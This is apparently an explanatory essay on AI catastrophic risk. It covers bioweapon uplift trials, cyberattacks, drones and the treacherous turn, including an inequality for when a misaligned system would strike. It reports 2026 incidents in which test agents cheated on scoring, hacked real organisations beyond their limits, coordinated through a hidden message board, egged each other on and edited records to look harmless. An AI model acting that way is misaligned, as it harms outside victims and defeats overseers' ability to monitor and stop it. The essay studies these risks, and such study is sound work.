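Whether they are right depends on how quickly people make such systems safer. If the chance of a disaster stayed at 1 percent a year, the total chance would reach about 40 percent over 50 years and keep rising towards certainty. If engineers halved the yearly chance every decade, the total would never exceed about 18 percent. Commercial aviation has improved in roughly this way, but a society that let AI run most of its infrastructure might have few small failures to learn from.

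### When more capable systems gain more access

The main objection to this view is that capability and access are linked. A shop owner wouldn't let a weak chatbot manage the company's bank account, but might well trust a system that had managed a thousand other accounts without a mistake. Stix and colleagues make this point about their own proposals. They expect economic and military competition to push people to give better systems more permissions in more dangerous places, until restrictions become very hard to maintain.

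Greater reliability could lead to greater harm. Suppose a new system fails a tenth as often as the old one, and its owners respond by giving it control of 100 times as much. If the damage from each failure grows in proportion, the expected damage is ten times what it was. The setting is still the immediate cause of the harm, but the owners put the system there because it was more capable.

People disagree about how quickly authority is being handed over to AI. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at careful institutions, such as hospitals buying a sepsis tool, while the boldest users determine how fast this happens. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a formal decision by their hospitals, and a survey in which 51 percent of government employees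 used AI daily or several times a week.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond in a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that such figures mix risky uses with mundane ones. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a reasonable use, because even an unreliable system can help a doctor spot an error.

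Both sides could be right about the doctors, because a system can have influence without formal permission. A chatbot that gives a second opinion has no formal authority over the patient. But if a tired doctor starts to follow its advice without checking, it has a good deal of authority in practice. Nobody decided to give it that authority, so an audit of the hospital's official permissions would miss it.

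Capable systems might also obtain access that nobody meant to give them, by persuading a person to grant it or exploiting a flaw in their restrictions. NotPetya, a simple program, did a version of this by collecting passwords from each infected computer and using them to enter others. But people had written that method in advance, and a more capable system might devise its own.

Kapoor and Narayanan revised part of their position after AI agents acted outside their tests in 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They had also paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, because they expected harm to come mainly from systems in widespread use. This is a substantial concession because their argument relies on people being able to tell where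 a system can't do much damage, and a test environment is supposed to be such a place.

They still think better control is a more promising investment than better alignment. They accept that the problem of controlling agents has not been solved, but they believe known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. Liability would give AI developers some of the motive that Knight Capital had, and the Robodebt officials lacked, to stop a failure.

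In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three of their critics agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decisions. They also say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned.

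They disagree about much stronger systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many limits on AI's power to remain outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. Their critics accept that restricting access works for weaker AI, but expect it to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If a system could persuade an engineer to give it new permissions, or get around its restrictions itself, its current access would be a poor guide to what it could soon reach.

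## How much limited AI helps people who want to cause mass harm

A limited AI system doesn't need access to equipment and materials if the person using it already has them. A disgruntled laboratory worker, for example, has both, as well as a motive, and might lack only good advice. The danger an AI model adds depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with it than without it.

Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. A chatbot's alarming answer provides almost no uplift if anyone could find it in a library. Researchers usually let one group use AI and the internet, restrict another to the internet, and compare their results. Assigning people to the groups at random makes it unlikely that the AI users were more talented to begin with.

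The result also depends on the task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and estimated that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI even beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But an attacker also has to get materials, do the work by hand and make the product function outside a laboratory, and an AI that is excellent at planning may help little with those steps.

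Multipliers can also mislead when the starting accuracy is low. A blog post about the study, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent, so the novices with AI were still wrong most of the time. Part of the problem was how the novices used the AI. On one virology test, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI 28 percent, and the latest models working alone 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. If people get better at using AI, uplift could rise even if the models stay the same.

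### More attackers or worse attacks

AI could enable more people to carry out an attack, or help the most capable attackers do more damage. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about both. He fears that if many malicious but otherwise average people had an easy way to kill millions, one of them eventually would, and that experts could cause more destruction than before.

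A simple formula shows how these effects differ:

Expected deaths = number of attempts × chance of success × deaths per success

Suppose 1,000 people each attempt an attack that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and would kill 5,000 people if it succeeded. The expected death toll is 500. If AI makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, the expected toll rises to 5,000, but each successful attack still kills the same number of people. If AI instead makes a successful attack ten times as deadly, the expected toll is also 5,000, but one attack can now kill 50,000. Helping novices do what experts can already do would therefore make severe harm more frequent, but it would raise the chance of a global catastrophe only if experts can already cause one.

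So far, few people with the skill to make a biological weapon have wanted to use one. According to Transformer, US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. But earning a doctorate takes years of steady work among colleagues who might notice something was wrong. A chatbot could give some of the same knowledge to people who would never get that far, so this record is less reassuring about AI than about biologists.

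Groups with both skill and motive have also failed late in the process. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people. Hundreds or even thousands might have died if the cult had released it more competently. Researchers have mostly tested whether AI helps with laboratory work, so they know less about whether it would help an attacker avoid mistakes like the cult's.

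### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with the physical laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together imitate producing a virus, using a harmless virus. Everyone had safety training and four hours of practice with AI models, but nobody taught them the biology. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The others could use the internet but not AI.

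Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Of the people with AI, 69 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55 percent of those without it. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

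The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It is evidence against very large uplift, but only from mid-2025 models, which are now well out of date.

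Many people attributed the result to a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from experience. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) checked this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the AI group's notebooks and conversations. In one task, 27 of the 60 people who requested materials used the wrong ones, and another four used the wrong method. Those choices required analysis, which the models should have been good at, but they often gave bad advice.

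Of the 29 people who planned this correctly, 12 (41 percent) completed the task. If all 60 had planned correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed it. The real number would probably have been lower, because people who recognised bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. However, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

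Such trials are slow. METR (2026) reports that this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR wants trials about twice a year to check whether quicker computer-based tests are still reliable.

An attack that requires many steps may remain unlikely to succeed even if AI gives good advice on some of them. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50 percent chance of success, which leaves less than a 1 percent chance of completing them all. If AI raised three of the steps to 90 percent, the overall chance would still be under 5 percent, but nearly six times as high as before. A chance that small might not tempt any one attacker, but the increase would matter if thousands of people tried.

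The trial supplied a laboratory and every material the participants needed. A real attacker would have to obtain these without attracting attention, and would need the manual skill that most participants lacked.

### Experts and new weapons

Experts need less help than novices and could do more damage with it, but nobody seems to have published a trial of AI-assisted experts doing this kind of work in a laboratory. METR explains that experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies' own tests.

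Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher, CB-2, if it could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

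The CB-1 classification doesn't necessarily contradict the trial, in which AI barely helped novices. Mythos 5.1 is more than a year newer than most of the models in the trial, and Anthropic describes the classification as conservative. It shows only that the company can't rule out the ability, which is weaker evidence than seeing novices use it.

Anthropic asked experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 helped them. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the rating for insight that few people in the world could provide. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, and it made mistakes, including figures that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Knowledgeable users tended to catch these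 mistakes, but others did not.

Anthropic also ran a harmless exercise in which biologists, each working with an expert in AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the general biologists' plans from those of plant-disease specialists. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. At least in planning, AI can bring a good scientist much closer to the level of a specialist.

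These tests are small. In a review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR points out that they may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three rating the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of those three found the model very useful and the other found it useless, so a different choice of experts could easily have changed the overall result.

Anthropic has also become less confident that its models fall short of CB-2. It wrote that its decision on CB-2 for Mythos 5, released in June, was "much less clear" than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce what teams had done with it in a 16-hour exercise, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. In *Fable and Mythos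 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it was too late.

Most people can't use the versions that the experts tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A malicious member of the public should therefore get less help than the ratings suggest, as long as the safeguards work and nobody publishes an equally capable model without them.

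### Forecasts of a human-caused pandemic

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results of the novice trial. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would finish, about five times the real figure. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts.

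The same people estimated the chance that humans would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, and it fell to 0.2 percent among those who answered again after learning the trial's results. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would raise the estimate to 0.7 percent.

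A yearly chance of 0.7 percent adds up to almost 7 percent over a decade, compared with 3 percent at the original rate. By this estimate, large uplift would roughly double an already serious risk. But a quarter of the forecasters' first estimates were at or below 0.005 percent and another quarter were at or above 1 percent, so the median makes the risk seem much better understood than it is.

### Models that design biological molecules

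Chatbots mostly help people find and apply existing knowledge. Biological design models learn from data about proteins or genomes, and can predict how a molecule will behave or propose a new one. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) describes an early view that chatbots would "raise the floor" by helping novices, while design models would "raise the ceiling" by helping experts make worse pathogens. If that view is right, design models matter more for the most extreme attacks, even though they are narrow and many are much cheaper to build than a leading chatbot.

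Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used these models to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced viruses that infected and killed bacteria. Such viruses don't infect people. A human pandemic virus would also have to get past the immune system and spread from person to person, and no public experiment has shown that a model can design one.

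A shortage of data may prevent this. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million in computing. The data it learned from cost about $12 billion and took scientists decades to collect. If dangerous designs require data that nobody has collected, better programming won't be enough. But Righetti and colleagues think some narrow but harmful abilities might need much less data, and companies keep paying for new data.

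Lack of expertise is becoming less of a barrier. In March 2026, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to weaken a safeguard in a published genome model. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. The altered model was worse than others already available, and its improvement on viruses it hadn't been trained on was not statistically significant. Still, the experiment shows that developers can't count on such safeguards being hard to undo.

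Someone still has to turn a design into physical material and test whether it works. Most people would need to order DNA from a company, which could then check the order. The United States has recently imposed new rules on such orders, according to an article in Science listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

Defenders can use the same design models to develop vaccines and treatments, and they have far more money and trained staff than any terrorist group. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, has £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, faster design would have done little to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna designed its vaccine within days in January 2020, but testing and approval took until December. A virus also keeps spreading while people make and distribute doses.

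AI could therefore help attackers more than defenders during the first months of an outbreak. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe exercises they ran for RAND, in which 119 participants, including senior officials and scientists, had to respond to a simulated pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Participants gave top priority to disease surveillance and early warning, perhaps because defenders would be at a disadvantage early on.

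### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack has few of the physical steps that make biological weapons difficult, so AI can do much more of the work itself. People were already able to disrupt Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and Colonial Pipeline in 2021, before AI agents existed.

| Attack | Part played by AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | None known | About 230,000 people lost power for a few hours |
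| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | None known | Fuel shortages, and a $4.4 million ransom |
| Spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 | An agent did most of the work | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets |
| Mexican government agencies, 2025–26 | Coding agents helped exploit software flaws | Nine agencies breached, with large amounts of private data exposed |
| Binance, October 2026 | Thieves hijacked one of the company's own AI tools | About $6.3 billion stolen |

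Anthropic attributed a 2025 hacking campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. It estimated that its coding agent, Claude Code, carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. The agent also exaggerated its successes, for example by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. AI saved them a lot of work, but the known damage was smaller than that of the Colonial Pipeline attack, which involved no AI agents.

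The same is true of the Mexican breach, which exposed private data but didn't shut down essential services. Neither case shows that AI can't do worse, since spies and data thieves usually try not to break anything.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was much larger. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The loss is well above the billion-dollar threshold for severe harm, though theft transfers wealth rather than destroying it as a blackout does. A Futurism report on Binance's investigation (2026) describes months of preparation, including fake job interviews.

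The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacked AI tool was the only new part of the theft, and that the other steps needed no AI. In Segal's view, the important change was that the victim had AI. If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI makes attackers more capable, and better evidence that companies create new ways for attackers to get in when they give AI tools access to valuable systems.

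To kill many people, a cyberattack would probably have to cut off an essential service, such as power or water, for weeks. Attackers would need detailed knowledge of the particular equipment and a way to stop engineers from repairing it. After a cyberattack cut power in Ukraine in 2015, crews restored it by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. A year later, attackers tried to do longer-lasting damage near Kyiv but took one substation offline only briefly. AI could shorten the months of study that such attacks require, but attackers would still need access to the equipment.

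Attackers' motives also limit the harm. A criminal gang wants its victims to be able to pay, and a government that attacks another country's grid risks retaliation. A group that only wanted destruction would have neither reason to hold back, and it would gain the most from an agent that could replace a team of skilled hackers.

Defenders have some advantages in cybersecurity that they lack in biology. They can search their own code before an attacker does, and an update fixes a flaw on every computer that installs it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws in a test by Anthropic. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that each round of searching with Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws. But the newest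 model was still about twice as good at finding them as the one before, so the earlier searches had missed many flaws that a better model could find.

People disagree about who should have such models. By June 2026 Anthropic had given about 200 organisations early access to its least restricted ones. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argues in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that this "barely moves the needle", and that defenders need wide access to keep up with attackers. Wide access also helps attackers, so Anthropic has tried to separate defensive uses from offensive ones. From version 5.1, the public model can look for flaws in source code, but its safeguards are meant to stop it from building attacks. This should favour defenders because they always have their own source code, but attackers can also search the many programs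 whose code is public.

After a flaw is found, someone still has to repair it. A browser company can send a fix to most of its users within days, while a water utility may run the same equipment for decades and have nobody available to update it. If freely downloadable models remain 3 to 12 months behind the best ones, defenders have about that long to install repairs before anyone can run a similar model without safeguards. AI may therefore make well-maintained software safer while making old infrastructure easier to attack.

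### Cheap drones

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. It needs only narrow AI, because recognising a human figure and steering towards it is much easier than planning a war.

Small drones could in principle kill people on a very large scale, but only in industrial quantities. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 for roughly $2.6 billion, or just under $600 each. If one drone in five killed someone, killing 10,000 people would take 50,000 drones and about $30 million, and killing 10 million would take 50 million drones and about $30 billion. A rich terrorist group might find $30 million, but it would struggle to arm, store and launch 50,000 drones without anyone noticing. Only a government could realistically attempt the larger attack.

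Small drones also have short ranges and carry little explosive, and many people could shelter indoors. AI doesn't relieve the shortage of explosives or launch sites, but it removes the need for a pilot for each drone and for a radio link that defenders can jam.

Limited AI also removes the need for large numbers of people willing to kill. In Rwanda in 1994, well over a hundred thousand people took part in murdering at least half a million, mostly with simple weapons. A government with enough autonomous drones could kill as many people with a small staff.

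AI can also help defenders by guiding the guns and interceptors that shoot down drones. Armies can protect a base or a power station this way, but protecting every street in a city is far more expensive than attacking a few of them. People attacked by their own government might have no air defences, because the government would control the guns and interceptors.

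## Whether weak autonomous systems would act early and could be stopped

An AI agent can cause harm that no human chose, as well as harm chosen by terrorists, hackers or generals. A misaligned agent that is too weak to defeat humanity might try to get what it wants anyway and fail, or it might behave well until it is stronger.

If weak systems wait, severe harm becomes less likely but extinction may become more likely. A system does no damage while it waits, and its developers may replace it before it acts. However, people would have no failed attempts to learn from, and the first attempt they saw might succeed.

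### The treacherous turn

In what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once nobody can stop it. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons why an AI might cooperate at first. A weak AI may get more of what it wants by trading with people than by fighting them, and its programmers could shut it down or change its aims if it seemed unfriendly. Neither reason applies once the AI can take what it wants and resist its programmers.

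The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016 that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, since lies are hard to keep up. Some people call his alternative a "sordid stumble", in which an AI with bad values reveals them before it has learned to deceive people well. According to LessWrong, such a stumble is less likely if many tasks reward an AI for being capable and few reward it for having exactly the same goals as a human.

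An AI might also never go through a phase of clumsy lying. Suppose a company trains a news feed to pick stories that users will label "unbiased". The feed could gradually get better at shaping users' opinions so that they apply the label more often. It would be manipulating people from the start, without a distinct first lie that anyone could catch.

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI safety researcher Hubinger gives another reason to expect no warning. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will probably use copies of the same few models or build their own in nearly the same way. If one copy is secretly misaligned, the others probably are too, and they may have similar goals. They could all wait for the best moment to act together, which would make recovery much harder.

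In the comments, a sceptic replied that this assumed a sudden jump from AI that can barely deceive anyone to AI that can coordinate a perfect betrayal. If progress were gradual, the sceptic argued, an incompetent system might try to deceive people and get caught, or a system facing replacement might try a plan despite its low chance of success. Hubinger answered that a system would have less reason to take such a risk if its replacement was likely to have similar goals.

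Another commenter argued that the treacherous turn doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. An AI needs to be good at taking over, deceiving people and judging whether it could take over yet. If all three abilities improve gradually but the AI becomes good at the last two first, it won't try until it is likely to win. Similarly, a ship's captain may get no warning of a mutiny because sensible mutineers keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them. The commenter disagreed that failed attempts to take over the world, which they called "sordid stumbles", would come before a successful one.

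The sceptic accepted that there might be no failed takeover, but still expected smaller disasters. The sceptic gave rough probabilities for several kinds of warning, assuming that progress was gradual and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AI could do that much damage.

| Kind of warning | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage | An assistant lies about what it can do | 95% |
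| Something comparable to a crime | An AI running a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage that would be huge news | An AI blows up a building and hides its plan | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | An AI releases an engineered pandemic that fails to kill everyone | 20% |

These were one person's guesses, made when GPT-3 was a leading language model, but they show how little the two commenters disagreed about severe harm. Someone can think a failed takeover is unlikely and still expect AI to do a lot of damage first.

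### When acting early makes sense

A simple inequality shows what the choice depends on. As an illustration, suppose that a successful takeover is worth 100 percent to a system and a failed one is worth nothing. The system acts now only if both of these are true:

Chance of success now > value of cooperating

Chance of success now > chance that its aims survive retraining × chance of success later

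Suppose the system has a 2 percent chance of success if it acts now and would have a 30 percent chance later. If its aims have a 50 percent chance of surviving until then, waiting gives it a 15 percent chance of success, so it waits. If they have only a 5 percent chance of surviving, waiting gives it a 1.5 percent chance, and it may act now. The two options are equal when the aims' chance of surviving is just under 7 percent. Even below that, the system would keep cooperating if it expected cooperation to be worth more to it than a 2 percent chance of success.

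Frequent retraining could therefore produce the warnings that Hubinger doubts will come. But if companies use similar training methods each time, some later model may well share the system's aims, so those aims could have a high chance of surviving even though no single model lasts more than a few months.

Better security lowers the chance that an attempt would succeed now, so it should prevent many early attempts. But a system that plans well would then wait until it was more capable, and the attempts that still happened would be more dangerous. People would be safer only if their defences kept improving at least as fast as the systems did.

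The inequality also assumes that the system judges its chances correctly. If it believed that its 2 percent chance was 20 percent, it would act even with a 50 percent chance of survival. This is why titotal expects faulty systems to act first.

A system with a goal much smaller than world domination has little reason to wait until it is more powerful. For example, an agent whose goal is to pass a test that ends tonight can't succeed later, so it would break rules as soon as doing so seemed useful, even if it was weak.

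### Harm without a plan to take over

In 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests at three institutions. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In its *Incident Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

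Hacking is a crime when people do it, so these incidents roughly match the second row of the sceptic's table. None of the three institutions found that its agents were trying to gain power for themselves. The agents were mostly trying to finish their assigned tasks, and they went much too far.

OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents had already got an answer by cheating, but they believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to get around this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the extra hacking did not raise their scores.

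AISI also found that the task's difficulty contributed to the misbehavior. A mistake in the instructions led some agents to think they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI had not told any of the agents not to deceive real people, because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need that instruction.

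Anthropic's models, by contrast, had instructions that wrongly stated they had no internet access, so they mistook the real systems they reached for part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

The excuse doesn't explain everything the models did. In all four runs that affected one company, Claude Opus 4.7 realised that the company was real and carried on anyway. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then decided that it wasn't, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. A newer research model realised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns against drawing conclusions from three cases.

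Whether an agent attacks to gain power or to get a good score matters for predicting disasters, even if it makes little difference to a victim. An agent that goes too far in pursuit of a task has no reason to wait until it can defeat humanity, so its failures should start early and become more harmful as agents become more capable. This supports the view that harm grows gradually.

This is much weaker evidence against the treacherous turn. A system that was waiting for a better moment would have behaved well in these tests, so nobody would have noticed it. Some of the agents also hid what they were doing. When people publicly questioned one agent that AISI was testing, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. An agent may deceive people if that helps it finish a task, even if it has no long-term plan.

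Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the incident's outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. It would be the last if later systems hid their actions better. But many agents will probably keep going too far in ways people can see, because people give each new model harder tasks and more access.

Harm can also come from ordinary errors, especially when many copies of a model make the same one. The CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers within minutes because they all ran the same faulty software. If a million copies of an AI agent managed companies' payments, one misleading message could fool all of them on the same day. Hubinger's point about similar models applies here, although these copies could cause harm without coordinating or having goals.

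Rare behaviour can still be a problem when people use agents on a large scale. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs a day would produce about 43 break-ins a day. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower, because the models in these tests were given hacking tasks and ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise the computer systems around them when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls.

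### How bad behaviour spreads among agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used the same unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13. Within four hours they worked out a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring system accept it.

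The agents could do more together than any one of them could alone. Some looked for weaknesses, while others searched for passwords or coordinated the work. An agent that got stuck could continue from where another had stopped. Testing only one agent would therefore have underestimated what the group could do.

The messages also weakened some agents' objections. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after recognising that nobody had asked it to attack a real company. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and continued, although neither agent had authority to approve the attack.

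Other agents refused. Some read the message board, recognised that the group was hacking a real company and left. Others argued against particular tactics, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These differences complicate the argument that either all similar AI systems will betray people or none will. Many of these agents were copies of one model, yet they made opposite choices because they had seen different messages and worked on different tasks.

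OpenAI believes the habit of exchanging messages began in training, where it had taught some agents to work together using approved tools. A few agents without those tools then found other ways to communicate, and the most serious cases became more common as one training run went on. Sharing ways to cheat on a test is far less harmful than killing people, but a more harmful habit could spread through a large group of agents in the same way before anyone intervened.

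Agents can influence each other without running at the same time. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left behind.

### Noticing a problem and stopping it

People can stop an agent only after they notice what it is doing. In the 2026 incidents, noticing generally took much longer than stopping.

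| Tests run by | What the agents affected | Time before the tester noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face's servers and some private data, plus OpenAI's own research systems | 11 days after the agents regained internet access on July 8 | OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the main model |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, including a database of real records | Up to about three months | One model stopped by itself, and Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests |
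| AISI | An open-source software project and some of the people who run it | Up to three days | AISI shut down the tests within about an hour |

AISI's response was the fastest. It noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of July 28, and within about an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on July 25. Stopping the agents instantly would have shortened the incident by only about an hour, while monitoring the test as it ran might have shortened it by days.

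The agents did little damage in that time, partly because other people were careful. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into the open-source project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident, but warns that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people staying alert. A busier reviewer, or one facing a more persuasive agent, could have accepted the code.

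Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed the longest. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found them on July 24, after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check its old records. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, harmful code ran on 15 real systems before a public software library's automatic checks removed it about an hour later, protecting people who did not know that an AI agent was responsible.

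OpenAI's case shows that people can notice what agents are doing without understanding it. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an investigation. It blocked one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' message board. But the people in charge of the response did not know what the board was or why it mattered, so they allowed testing to resume. By July 8, the agents had rebuilt it and were back on the internet.

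Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI noticed its agents' activity. OpenAI connected the two on July 20. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company already used such monitoring on many other systems, but not on these tests.

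That kind of monitoring depends on models continuing to write down what they are really doing. The agents in this incident often did so, and one noted that its actions were "arguably unauthorized". A system that was trying to avoid detection would presumably disclose less.

The damage could have been much worse. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the agents gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's code, although the company found no unauthorised change in any software it released. Many other organisations rely on Hugging Face, so a harmful change might have reached them too. NotPetya spread from one company's software update in much this way and did most of its damage within a day. A response that took 11 days, or even three, would be too late to stop an attack that fast.

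OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It also hopes to make some systems shut down automatically. Pausing within 30 minutes would have limited the damage from most known software disasters, though Knight Capital would still have lost about $300 million.

Outsiders can't yet judge how well companies detect these problems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and the research group Redwood Research to investigate only the events of July 7 to 13. That period leaves out the signs that staff saw in May and the days after July 13 when the agents were attacking OpenAI's own network.

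The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Nobody knows how many other incidents the developers have missed. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents it documented, and wants them to be able to run the models and examine their training data.

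### Copies that nobody controls

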